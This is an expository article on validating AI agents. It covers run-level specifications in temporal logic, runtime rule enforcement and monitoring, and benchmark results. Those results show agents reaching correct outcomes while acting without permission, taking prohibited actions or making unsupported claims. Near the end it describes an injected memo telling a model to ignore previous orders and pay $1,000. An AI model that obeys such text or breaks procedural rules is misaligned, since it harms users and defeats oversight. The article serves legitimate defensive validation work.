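# Validating AI agents: specifications of bounded autonomy, adversarial test runs, runtime monitoring and audit evidence

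## Why agents are judged by whole runs and not by single answers

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, reading what they return and choosing its next step accordingly. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that generates text, including the agent's tool calls. Organisations already use agents in software engineering, healthcare and customer service. Validating an agent means gathering evidence that it behaves acceptably in the setting where it will work. For an ordinary program, much of that evidence comes from comparing its outputs with known correct answers. But even if an agent's final answer is correct, checking it doesn't show whether the agent acted acceptably earlier in the run, when it may have moved money, changed records or written to strangers.

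One execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop, is a run. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of how engineers validate such systems, describe the course of a run as a *trajectory*, a finite sequence ordered in time:

$$\tau = \big((s_0, a_0, m_0), \dots, (s_T, a_T, m_T)\big)$$

The state $s_t$ holds what matters about the agent and its surroundings at step $t$, including its memory, the documents it has retrieved and the contents of a database. The action $a_t$ is what the agent does at that step, which may be a tool call, a message, a handover to someone else or a stop. The annotation $m_t$ records the circumstances of the step, such as the name of the tool, the time and the version of the data. The definition is deliberately loose, in that an observer may see only part of the state, and the annotations need only be good enough to reconstruct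 why a step happened and what effects it had outside the agent.

Mirto and colleagues call a system agentic if it keeps state between steps, if it acts on its surroundings, and if its intermediate behavior matters. An escalation, a recovery or a stop can therefore be wrong even when the final answer is right. Some industrial and vehicle software also fits this description, and part of the validation literature comes from those fields.

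### A constructed example: the refund agent

In a constructed example, an online shop has a customer-service agent with five tools. The agent can look up an order, verify a customer's identity, issue a refund, ask a human or send a message. The shop wants it to settle complaints while following five rules.

- R1: The agent verifies the customer's identity before it issues any refund.
- R2: A human approves any refund over $200 before the agent issues it.
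- R3: There is at most one refund per order.
- R4: After two failed identity checks, the agent hands over to a person within three steps.
- R5: The order data behind a refund are at most 60 minutes old.

In the constructed run below, a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived broken and asks for the money back.

| Step | State before the action | Action | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complaint open, identity unverified | Look up the order | 10:02, order tool |
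| 1 | Order found: $64, delivered, no earlier refund | Issue a refund of $64 | 10:03, order data 1 minute old |
| 2 | Refund on the books, identity unverified | Verify the customer's identity | 10:04, check passed |
| 3 | Refund on the books, identity verified | Tell the customer that $64 is on its way | 10:05, message tool |
| 4 | Refund on the books, identity verified, customer informed | Stop | 10:05 |

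The agent broke R1 because it paid at step 1 and didn't check the customer's identity until step 2. The message is accurate, the amount is right, the final state shows a verified identity, and R2 to R5 hold. This customer was genuine, but if a stranger had entered the order number, the agent would have paid the stranger before detecting the problem a minute later.

R3 is the only one of the five rules that a tester could check from the final state alone, by counting refunds. R1 and R2 concern the order of events, R4 a number of steps, and R5 a timestamp that exists only in the annotations. If the shop's log had no timestamps, nobody could check R5 afterwards.

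### Right endings, broken rules

Real test runs often look like the constructed one. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) in which agents act on behalf of patients, graded 1,974 runs on both the outcome and the route to it. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of them, about 28%. Of these 254 runs, 164 lacked a necessary permission, 126 contained an action or message without evidence for it, and 88 contained a prohibited action; some runs belong in more than one group. The share of successful runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the lightest simulated worlds to 45% in the hardest, so an easy test suite will understate how often an agent breaks rules. The share also differed between models. Claude Opus 5 had the highest completion rate, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of the runs it completed, compared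 with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a higher but less alarming figure. Of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that scored perfectly on τ², 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. τ² is a customer-service benchmark that checks the final database and the agent's final communication. One of the violations, found in 128 of the study's 140 Claude runs, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The protocol forbids this, but the database can still end up correct. Most businesses could tolerate this more easily than an action taken without permission. A violation rate means little without the list of rules behind it, and the 28% and the 83% measure different things.

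*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) has a name for the pattern, *corrupt success*: the agent reaches the correct end state through procedural violations. Its score multiplies the ordinary success mark $U$ by six further marks, four for procedure and two for the quality of the interaction:

$$U'(\tau) = U(\tau)\cdot I_1(\tau)\cdot I_2(\tau)\cdots I_6(\tau)$$

If any of the six scores is zero, the success does not count. On this measure, GPT-5's corrupt success rate was about 27%, and no model reliably completed tasks in full compliance more than 24% of the time.

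A plainer measure is the *safe success rate*, which *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly while its actions satisfy the safety property. Refused tasks count in the total, so an agent that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that breaks a rule every time. The constructed refund run fails on this measure, although it counts as a success on an outcome score.

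### What component testing takes for granted

Software engineers have good methods for checking each part of a program and then how the parts fit together. Mirto and colleagues list five assumptions behind those methods that hold less well for agents. The refund examples below are also invented.

Repeatability is the assumption that the same test gives the same result or a predictably equivalent one. Language models usually pick their output partly at random, so two identical complaints can lead to different runs, one with the identity check before the refund and one with it after. *DetourBench* (2026) tests agents that move through linked pages towards an answer. In a version of its tasks that left out one helpful sentence, the model deepseek-v3.2 succeeded on 38% of single attempts, but it succeeded on all three attempts for only 8% of problems. The second figure would also be 38% if the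 model always solved the same problems and always failed the others, and about 5.5% if every attempt had an independent 38% chance of success. The result is close to what independent attempts would produce, which a tester who ran each problem only once could not have discovered.

Component testing also relies on decomposition, in which evidence about the parts, together with tests of a limited set of interactions, supports a claim about the whole. In the refund run, all five tools can work correctly because the fault is in the order of the calls, which no tool controls. A suite that tests every tool call in isolation would pass despite the fault.

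Another assumption is that requirements are complete and that a tester can write them down as explicit properties of inputs and outputs. Agents tend to receive goals such as "escalate appropriately", which are partial and depend on context. R4 specifies one part of that goal, but it doesn't cover a customer who passes the identity check and then mentions a lawyer.

Tests often assume a bounded environment, which is hard to find in practice. Testers replace external systems with stable simulations. For example, a simulated order database always answers promptly and in the same format, whereas the real one can time out during a sale, and an employee can refund an order by phone while the agent is still handling it.

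The last assumption is that correctness established before release will last. Suppose the order tool reported amounts in cents during testing and an update switches it to dollars. The agent now reads a $250 refund as $2.50 and skips the approval that R2 requires. The agent itself hasn't changed, and the test results from before the update don't show the error.

An experienced tester might object that little of this is new, and Mirto and colleagues largely concede the point. Classical practice never assumed that correct functions would automatically make a correct system. People who test concurrent and distributed software have dealt with varying results for decades, and engineers of vehicles and plants are used to changing surroundings. Mirto and colleagues claim only that three problems are specific to agents, or at least worse in them, which is easier to defend than a general claim that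 testing has broken down. First, agents' possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can list the acceptable trajectories in advance, so any oracle (whatever decides whether a test run passed) is bound to be partial. Second, their interfaces depend on natural language and on the meaning of tool descriptions, which work as contracts even though nobody has specified them, and which can change silently. Third, their memory makes behaviour depend on history, so changes accumulate within a single deployment.

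The older methods are still useful within limits. Component tests suit any part whose output depends consistently on its input, such as the arithmetic of a partial refund. Contract tests suit the boundary between agent and tool, for example to check whether the order tool returns a timestamp. Hazard analysis works when it covers a particular tool call or handover. Fault injection, which deliberately makes a part fail, works on tool responses and on messages between agents. Change control applies to model versions and tool formats, and would have caught the switch from cents to dollars.

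A shop can also enforce some rules in the tools. If the refund tool rejects any call without a verified identity, R1 becomes an ordinary property of one component, and a few conventional tests cover it. The same approach works for R3. R4 is harder because it requires the agent to do something within a certain time, and a tool that only rejects calls cannot make the agent act. According to Mirto and colleagues, none of the classical methods alone provides a way to combine findings about components into a claim about whole trajectories.

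### From a rule to a claim

Gathering evidence about whole runs takes several kinds of work, and rule R5 in the constructed example shows how they connect. The hazard behind the rule is a double refund, which can happen when a colleague refunds an order by phone and the agent, working from an older copy of the record, refunds it again.

*Specifying* turns that worry into a condition that a machine can check, in this case a comparison of two times. (Rules about order and deadlines, like R1 and R4, need temporal logic, a notation for what must hold before, after or until something else.) *Testing* produces runs that might break the condition, for instance by making the order tool return a copy that is 90 minutes old. In live use, a *monitor* computes the age of the data at every refund. If the data is too old, an *intervention* holds the refund until the agent has fetched a fresh copy. The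 *record* keeps the times, the monitor's verdict and what happened next. Together these support the *claim* that refunds are based on order data no more than 60 minutes old, and an outsider can trace that claim back to the hazard. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such claims to their evidence.

Mirto and colleagues build the same chain for a hypothetical medical case, in which an agent prepares advice on medication from laboratory results that are 105 minutes old, when the limit is 60. They add that the claim expires when the tool's format or the freshness policy changes. The 60-minute limit is illustrative in both cases and was not derived from a study. A real limit would have to come from an analysis of how fast the data change and how serious an error would be.

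The word "monitoring" covers several different activities, and a team that has one of them can easily believe it has the others. Observing records what an agent does without judging it. Anomaly detection finds departures from expected or learned behaviour, which are not the same as broken rules. If the constructed agent had always paid before checking, a detector trained on its history would not have flagged the kettle run. The same detector might flag a harmless complaint because it was in Welsh.

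Formal verification means proving that a model of the system satisfies a property in every behaviour the model allows. A proof that the refund tool rejects calls without a verified identity would show that the model satisfies R1, but not whether the identity check can distinguish a customer from an impostor.

Intervening limits immediate harm, but the monitor needs authority over the agent and enough time to act before the money is sent. The system then has to recover. While the refund is on hold, the customer still has a broken kettle and no money, so the system must run the identity check and resume, or bring in a person. If designers only build in blocking, they may get an agent that rarely breaks rules but also completes few tasks.

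### What the surveys can support

Research on validating AI agents is young, and its two main surveys need to be read with some care. One is a mapping study by Mirto and colleagues, which classifies and counts publications without grading their quality. They searched five databases for work from January 2019 to March 2026, found 4,767 distinct records and another 49 candidates by other routes, and kept 262 papers. Of these, 209 date from 2025 or later, and 111 were still preprints. They sorted the papers by main concern, with 105 on behaviour, 61 on safety, 47 on several agents together, 35 on evidence for regulators, and 14 on whether a validation result stays valid over time.

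Fourteen is a small number for the problem that the switch from cents to dollars illustrates. Two other counts also matter for anyone who hopes to apply this work: 175 of the 262 papers used simulated environments against 54 with real ones, and 190 involved no human at all. The constructed refund agent, with its ask-a-human tool and its live order database, is therefore some distance from what researchers typically study. (The reviewers did not check these two counts independently.)

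A single reviewer did all the screening, and nobody rescreened a sample of the rejected records, so the size of any selection bias is unknown. A second reviewer sorted the 262 included papers by main concern and agreed with the first on 226 of them. The first reviewer counted 14 papers on validity over time and the second counted 10, so few of the papers the search found focus on that topic under either set of labels. The share on regulation is much less reliable. It falls from 13.4% to 3.9% without the papers that came only from IEEE Xplore, an engineering database for which the search terms included the survey's own vocabulary. Behaviour has the most papers largely because researchers publish many benchmarks (97 of the 105 papers contribute one), and the counts don't measure how good those benchmarks are.

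Dantas and colleagues cover a narrower topic and evaluate the studies they find. They systematically reviewed how people specify, verify and enforce safety rules for language-model agents. They searched six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026, screened 71 records and included 38 studies, again with one reviewer. In September, three of them repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. The three agreed well with one another, but they found 11 relevant records that the original review lacked, ten of which had been available in May. All three also judged three of the 38 included studies to be out of scope. The team deserves credit for publishing these results, but ten missed records is a lot for a review of 38 studies.

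The certainty of the evidence was rated with GRADE, a four-level scheme from clinical medicine. Of the field's nine principal claims, none is rated High, two are Moderate and seven are Very Low, a rating which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the published one. The usual reasons are a single study, a narrow domain and no independent replication. One of the two Moderate claims is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases. The benchmark dates from 2024, so the result describes agents of that time. The other is that language models translate requirements into temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but this figure does not measure whether the formulas have the intended meaning.

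Even these ratings are somewhat generous. Observational evidence starts at Low under GRADE's own guidelines, but Dantas and colleagues start every claim at High because, they argue, a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring resembles a controlled study. They advise readers who prefer the stricter starting point to lower each rating by one level, which would leave no claim in the field above Low.

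## Specifying what an agent may, must and must not do

The refund agent's five rules already form a small specification. An employee could use them to judge a few dozen runs by hand, but software that judges every run needs them in a stricter form. A *bounded-autonomy specification* is a machine-checkable statement of what an agent may, must and must not do that leaves the choice of steps to the agent. Each checkable condition in it is a *contract*, which applies to one step or to a whole trajectory. Mirto and colleagues recommend such contracts for loosely worded goals like "escalate appropriately".

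### Kinds of clause

*Permissions* list what the agent may do or access. The strictest kind is a capability limit, which makes a forbidden action impossible. If the shop gives the agent a database key that gives access only to the current customer's orders, no message can make the agent read anyone else's. The developers of Bosque, a programming language designed so that software can analyse its programs automatically, propose writing such limits into the definition of each tool. In their bank transfer example, one line specifies the only account that the call may draw on.

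*Prohibitions* list what the agent must not do and allow everything else, including actions nobody thought of. If the shop adds a sixth tool, which grants store credit, an agent limited only by prohibitions can use it from the first day, whereas an agent with a list of permissions can't use it until someone extends the list.

*Obligations* state what the agent must do, and in practice they need a deadline. R4 gives the agent three steps after the second failed check to hand over. Without that deadline, an agent still chatting forty steps later would not have broken the rule, because it could still hand over.

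A *budget* caps a running total. R3 is a budget of one refund per order, and the shop might add a cap of $2,000 in refunds per day or 30 tool calls per run. A daily cap works only if the counter persists across runs. The Bosque developers keep the payment limit in a setting outside the clause, so the same clause can serve users with different limits.

*Duties to escalate* require the agent to involve a person. R2 makes the agent wait for approval, while R4 makes it hand over the case. Both clauses should also name who responds and what happens if nobody does. Otherwise, an agent could wait all weekend for an approval and still comply with R2.

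*Limits on delegation* matter once the agent can pass work to another agent. If the refund agent may not pay out $250 alone but can ask a helper to do it, R2 has a hole. A sensible clause gives the helper no more permissions than the agent that called it, and charges the helper's refunds to the same budget. (Agents that work together as equals need contracts with duties on both sides.)

*Memory rules* govern what the agent may store, how long it may store it, and which memories may justify an action. The shop could forbid the agent from storing card numbers or relying on an identity check from last month's conversation. R5 is similar because it limits the age of the order data used to justify a refund.

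### Clauses instead of a script

Unlike a script, which fixes the steps, clauses only rule out some sequences. Suppose the agent settles the kettle complaint with four actions, each used once: it looks up the order, verifies the customer, issues the refund and sends a message. These actions can occur in 24 sequences. R1 requires the verification to come before the refund. R5 requires the lookup to come before the refund too, since otherwise the refund would not be based on dated order data. That leaves eight sequences, compared with one under a script. If the identity tool is down, for example, the agent can look up the order first and retry the verification afterwards.

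The five rules also allow behaviour that the shop may not want. In six of the eight orders, the agent tells the customer about the refund before issuing it. If the refund tool then rejects the call, the customer has a false promise in writing.

An advantage of fixed workflows is that software can check every path through them before release. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that does this in under a second for workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of the 18 workflows in its evaluation, 55% failed a policy that required a human gate. An agent that chooses its steps as it runs has no such graph to check, so its contracts have to apply to runs that nobody has specified in advance.

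### The refund rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with a few operators about time. Its building blocks are *atoms*, statements that are true or false at each step of a run. For the refund agent, "refund" is true at a step where the agent issues a refund, and "verified" is true at a step where an identity check passes. With $\tau$ for the run, $T$ for its last step and $i$ for the step under consideration, four operators are enough for most of the rules:

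$$
\begin{aligned}
\tau,i \models \mathbf{G}\,\varphi &\iff \varphi \text{ holds at every step from } i \text{ to } T \\
\tau,i \models \mathbf{F}\,\varphi &\iff \varphi \text{ holds at some step from } i \text{ to } T \\
\tau,i \models \mathbf{X}\,\varphi &\iff i<T \text{ and } \varphi \text{ holds at step } i+1 \\
\tau,i \models \mathbf{O}\,\varphi &\iff \varphi \text{ holds at some step from } 0 \text{ to } i
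\end{aligned}
$$

Logicians read them as "always", "eventually", "next" and "once". R1 then becomes

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{verified})$$

which means that always, if there is a refund, a check has passed at some earlier step. (Strictly, $\mathbf{O}$ includes the current step, but this agent does only one thing per step.) In the kettle run, step 0 contains no refund, so the condition holds there. Step 1 contains one, and neither step 0 nor step 1 contains a passed check. The condition fails at step 1, so the whole formula is false, and the check that passes at step 2 comes too late to matter.

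R4 is an obligation with a deadline:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{second failure} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{handover} \lor \mathbf{X}(\text{handover} \lor \mathbf{X}\,\text{handover}))\big)$$

Each $\mathbf{X}$ moves one step forward, so the formula requires a handover one, two or three steps after the second failed check.

Computer scientists first used this logic for systems meant to run forever, such as operating systems. An agent's run ends, so Dantas and colleagues define compliance with a variant, linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTL$_f$). At the last step of a run, $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ is false for any $\varphi$ because there is no next step. An agent that stops after the second failed check therefore breaks R4. The logic also has a weak "next" operator, which is true at the last step, and if R4 used it, the same agent would comply. A shop that writes R4 has to choose between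 the two operators depending on whether the agent may stop there.

### Which rules a partial run can refute

A property is a *safety* property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning, or prefix, that no continuation can repair. Once the agent has paid an unverified customer, nothing it does later can make the run satisfy R1. A property is a *liveness* property if every prefix can be continued into a run that satisfies it. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property because a customer who has waited through fifty steps may still get an answer at the fifty-first.

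| Rule | Formula | Shortest prefix that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| R1, identity | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{verified})$ | Ends in a refund with no earlier passed check |
| R2, approval | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund over \$200} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{approved})$ | Ends in a large refund with no earlier approval |
| R3, one refund per order | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{refund})$ | Ends in a second refund for the order |
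| R4, handover | As above | Ends three steps after the second failed check, with no handover |
| R5, fresh data | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{data age} \le 60\text{ min})$ | Ends in a refund based on older data |
| A duty to answer | $\mathbf{F}\,\text{answered}$ | None while the run continues |

All five of the shop's rules are safety properties, though R4 is one only because it has a deadline. A monitor built from the formulas can therefore report a violation as soon as it happens. For R1, R2, R3 and R5, it can also check the agent's proposed refund before the money moves. R4, the duty to answer, is violated only when the run ends with no answer.

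An agent that stops immediately satisfies all five rules, which is a weakness of any specification made only of safety properties. The duty to answer fixes this. Dantas and colleagues use "safety property" more loosely, for any temporal formula about a plan, so the term has a different meaning in their survey than in the older literature.

The formulas also depend on how their atoms are defined. R3 as written checks for a second refund only within one run, so if a customer complains again the next day and gets another refund in a new run, both runs pass. To catch this, the shop has to take the refund history from the order record. Similarly, a bare "approved" in R2 would let the approval of a $250 refund also cover a $900 refund later in the run. Bosque's transfer clause is more careful, requiring either an amount within the limit or an explicit approval in the event history for this payee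 and this amount. But the approval stays in the history after the payment, so as written it would also cover a second, identical transfer.

### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for rules that software can enforce while an agent runs. A rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. Their own opening example pauses a money transfer if the recipient is not a family member. In a constructed example, R2 would look like this:

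```
rule @approve_large_refund
trigger
    IssueRefund
check
    amount_over_200
    !human_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger event is an action the agent is about to take, a change in the surroundings, or the end of the task. The conditions under `check` describe the bad case, and the rule applies if all of them are true. The response can stop the agent, run a preset action, ask the user, or make the model re-examine its own plan. `user_inspection` asks the user, but in a customer-service chat the user is the person who wants the money, so the shop would have to route the question to an employee.

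Each condition is a function in ordinary code that returns true or false. The language has no temporal operators, so the function itself must check the earlier part of the run to implement "earlier" in R1 and R2. Programmers will find this convenient, but someone who reads only the rule can't tell whether `human_approved` means approval of this refund or of any refund. Other systems, such as Agent-C, accept constraints on sequences of actions directly.

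Wang and colleagues built the rules into LangChain, a common framework for agents, and tested them on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and wrote one rule per category. They report that the rules caught over 90% of unsafe code, but in their detailed results the rules flagged 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless.

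For a simulated household robot, 12 rules covered 250 hazardous tasks. With the rules in place, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions, compared with up to 79% in a single category without them. Its success on harmless tasks fell modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. In all eight driving scenarios taken from an earlier project, the car obeyed the traffic rule.

Wang and colleagues wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. The results show that the language can express known risks, but they provide much less evidence about risks that nobody has described.

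Processing the rules is fast. Reading in a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, in runs of about 25 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, in runs of about 10 seconds. These figures exclude the wait for a person's answer or a model's self-examination, which could be hours for R2.

### From a written policy to formal rules

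Writing 25 rules by hand is manageable, but few companies would do it for a whole policy handbook, and many will be tempted to have a language model translate the handbook into rules. Wang and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's o1, now an old model. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the household robot, the paper gives 95.56% as the precision (the share of alarms that were justified) in one place and as the share of risky cases caught in another. It also reports 70.96% for recall, which measures that same share of risky cases caught, so readers can't tell whether the rules missed about 4% of the hazards or about 29%.

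The individual errors are more informative than the totals. From a guideline about pouring liquids safely, the model produced a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Rules about sensitive files covered the files named in the examples but missed similar ones. All of these rules were well formed, and the software ran them without reporting an error.

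*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) is a larger test of how well models translate task descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). People use PDDL to describe the possible actions, a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can search for a solution. The tasks come from three toy worlds, in which a robot stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms or paints floor tiles.

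Judging a translation is hard because many different files can describe the same problem. For example, if two balls must end up on the floor of a room, the robot's two grippers must be empty, so a file can leave this out and still be correct. Zuo and colleagues therefore turn the translation and a reference solution into graphs of objects and facts. Their algorithm adds every fact that is true in all reachable goal states, then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

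Without special training, GPT-4o produced files that a program could read in 96.1% of cases and solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model the researchers trained for the task, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues cite this range, 24.8% to 34.2%, as evidence that specification is the field's bottleneck.

Many of these errors came from models that added object types to worlds whose definitions had none, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this. Such a mistake is closer to an error in notation than to a misunderstanding of the task. The figures are also out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), Rosa, Santos and colleagues ran newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, and Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right at the first attempt and all of them after a round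 of corrections. The sample is small and the set-up differs from the original, but the test was not trivially easy, since the small model GPT-4.1 mini got only 18% right at its first attempt. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), which translates informal goals for testing video games, also reports high correctness from current models, though some subtle errors and false positives remain.

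So the claim that models mistranslate most planning problems no longer holds for toy worlds. It is less clear how well they translate rules with times and numbers, such as R2, R4 and R5. Rosa and colleagues also tested a version of PDDL with durations and quantities. Automatic checks accepted 93% to 100% of the newer models' files, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. Exact matching is too strict a test because it rejects files with harmless differences. On the Planetarium problems, Opus 4.7 matched the reference exactly in 77% of cases, although all its final files were equivalent to it. The study has no equivalence check for the harder problems, so the true rate of correct translations lies between the exact-match and acceptance rates.

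Results for translation into temporal logic itself are worse, though they again come from older models. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator that forces its output to follow the grammar of the logic. Of its formulas, 93.7% were grammatical, and 86.2% also passed checks that some run can satisfy the formula and that the formula is not trivial. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), given five examples to learn from, produced the intended meaning in 15.4% of cases. Current models may well do better, but the gap between passing the checks and having the right meaning still matters, because at least 58% of the translator's formulas passed every automatic check and meant something other than what was intended.

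This can easily happen with R1. Suppose the shop's handbook has the sentence "Refunds require identity verification", and a model translates it as $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{verified})$. The formula is grammatical, and some runs satisfy it while others break it. But it only requires a check to follow every refund at some point, so the kettle run passes even though the agent paid first and checked afterwards. Dantas and colleagues call it false assurance when a correct verifier applies a wrong formula and reports no violation.

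### Checking the translation

A shop translating its own policy has no reference solution to compare with, as a benchmark does, but it can write down a few runs whose verdict everyone agrees on and check its translation against them. The constructed table below does this for three candidate versions of R1. The last version uses the operator $\mathbf{U}$, "until", to require that a check passes at some point and that no refund comes before the first passed check.

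| Run | Right verdict | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{verified})$ | $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{verified})$ | $\neg\text{refund}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{verified}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, then verify | Fail | Fail | **Pass** | Fail |
| Verify, then pay | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Answer a question, no refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
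| Pay, never verify | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The verdicts in bold are wrong. The version with "eventually" gives the wrong verdict on two runs. The version with "until" gives the right verdict on every run that contains a refund. It fails only on the run with the harmless question, because it requires an identity check even when the customer never asked for money. A tester who collects only runs that violate the rule would miss this error.

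*Mutating* the rule tests whether the examples are good enough. The tester changes the rule slightly, such as by raising R4's deadline from three steps to four, and runs all the examples again. If every verdict stays the same, the examples don't distinguish between the two deadlines, and the set needs a run in which the handover comes at exactly the fourth step. Similarly, detecting a change in R2 from "over $200" to "$200 or more" requires a run with a refund of exactly $200. The method also reveals questions the written policy leaves open, such as whether two failed checks count if a successful one came between them.

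A rule can pass every test run because its trigger never occurs. For example, if the log records an action as `refund_issued` but the rule checks for `refund`, the condition is never met. Testers can catch this by counting how often each rule's trigger occurs in the test runs and treating any rule with a count of zero as untested. A stricter check replaces the rule's requirement, the part that applies once the trigger occurs, with "false". If the runs still pass, none of them reached that requirement.

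People also have to review the rules, preferably using examples, because few managers can read a formula. A reviewer can judge a plain sentence generated from the rule, together with one run that the rule accepts and one that it rejects. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe two translators, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, that ask the user about ambiguous requirements. These questions reduce errors but don't eliminate them, and the survey found no study with an error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

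The evidence for having another model do the review is poor. In the main experiments of Rosa and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini also acted as a critic that compared each file with the original description. When the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as random guessing would get right. The critic accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. On one group of problems, corrections based on such feedback lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. A stronger critic might do better, and 24 verdicts are too few to say much about critics in general.

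### Proving the policy code before use

*VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that adds a proof between the translation and the live agent. The system takes a description of the agent and a security request in ordinary language, and generates a policy function and formal constraints on it. After several rounds of refinement, a verifier must prove that the code satisfies the constraints. In live use, the function checks each action before the agent executes it. If it finds a violation, the system can end the task, block the action or start a dialogue in which the agent replans.

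For R2, an example policy function would allow a refund if the amount is at most $200 or a human has approved it. The constraint would be that whenever the function allows a refund of more than $200, an approval exists. A tester might try $199, $200 and $201, whereas a proof that the function meets the constraint covers every possible amount. The proof is feasible because it concerns a few lines of code, not the language model that drives the agent.

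The proof shows only that the code satisfies the constraints, which may not match what the shop wanted. Because the code and the constraints come from the same request, a single misreading can affect both. The constructed function also allows a refund of −$50, which might charge the customer's card, and the proof still succeeds because no constraint rules out negative amounts. (The transfer clause in Bosque does require a positive amount.) The example runs and the human review are therefore still necessary, and they should cover the constraints as well as the code.

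The Bosque developers want to apply the same idea to an agent's plan. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay Tom half of a lunch bill. The agent writes a short program that finds Tom's request, gets the amount from a model and makes the transfer. Before the program runs, a checker can detect that the amount might exceed the payment limit and that the program never requests approval. It could also flag what is missing while the agent is still writing the program. This is a proposal, and the developers report no evaluation of its safety.

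### Clauses that need judgement

Formal methods are worst at handling clauses like "Escalate when appropriate". The shop can replace this clause with conditions that a machine can evaluate, as R4 does, and add others, such as handing over when a customer mentions an injury or a lawyer. The agent will still miss a customer who is plainly in distress but uses none of the listed words, and it will escalate unnecessarily when a customer mentions buying the kettle for a law firm.

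The alternative is to let a model judge the condition at each step:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{needs a person} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}(\text{handover} \lor \mathbf{X}(\text{handover} \lor \mathbf{X}\,\text{handover}))\big)$$

The atom "needs a person" is now a judge's opinion, so this rule is less exact than R4, even though it looks similar. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 conversations need a person, and that the judge recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It catches 18 and misses two, but it also hands over 49 conversations that didn't need it, so only about a quarter of the 67 cases staff receive are real. That calculation assumes one verdict per conversation, whereas the operator $\mathbf{G}$ requires one at every step. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless conversations would be handed to a person ($1 -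 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$). Verdicts on neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the real figure would be lower, but a judge that looks acceptable on single messages can still raise too many false alarms over whole runs.

In AgentSpec, a model can write the condition once, as code, which people can then read, test and correct. If a model instead decides in every run whether the condition is met, people have no fixed code to check, and the model's verdict on the same conversation may change from one day to the next. The people it judges can also try to influence it. In an example from the Bosque developers, Tom's payment request has a memo telling the model to ignore previous orders and pay him $1,000, and a model that reads the memo to decide whether the payment is fine also reads that instruction. Using the agent's own model as the judge adds another problem, because a model that generates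 an unsafe plan can also justify it, as Dantas and colleagues note.

Omissions from the specification are a separate problem, which better judgement about the existing clauses doesn't solve. Announcing the refund before payment breaks no rule, and neither does sending a message that reveals another customer's address. Shops will find some of these omissions by asking, for each tool, what harm it could do even if the agent followed every rule. For the refund agent, this would quickly show that none of the five rules restricts what the message tool may send.

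### Formal rules or a policy in plain language

If the agent's work needs this much judgement, a shop might skip the formulas, give a model the whole handbook and have it check whether each run complies. Nobody has to translate the policy into formulas, so no meaning is lost that way, and the people who own the policy can read and change it. A model can classify water as good for a houseplant and bad for a laptop without anyone listing the two objects, and it may detect a harm that no rule mentions. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which model judges reviewed plans for household tasks with up to 90% recall and 100% precision. They also place that study in their high-risk-of-bias group, which includes studies that rely on model judges without an independent standard of truth.

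Formal rules work better than written principles when someone needs to rely on the verdict. The same run gets the same verdict every time, and the check takes milliseconds and can be repeated by an outsider. Software can also test whether two formulas contradict each other, which it can't do for written principles. Dantas and colleagues give the example of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written list of 58 principles. Two principles may conflict, and nobody can prove that the model complies with any one of them.

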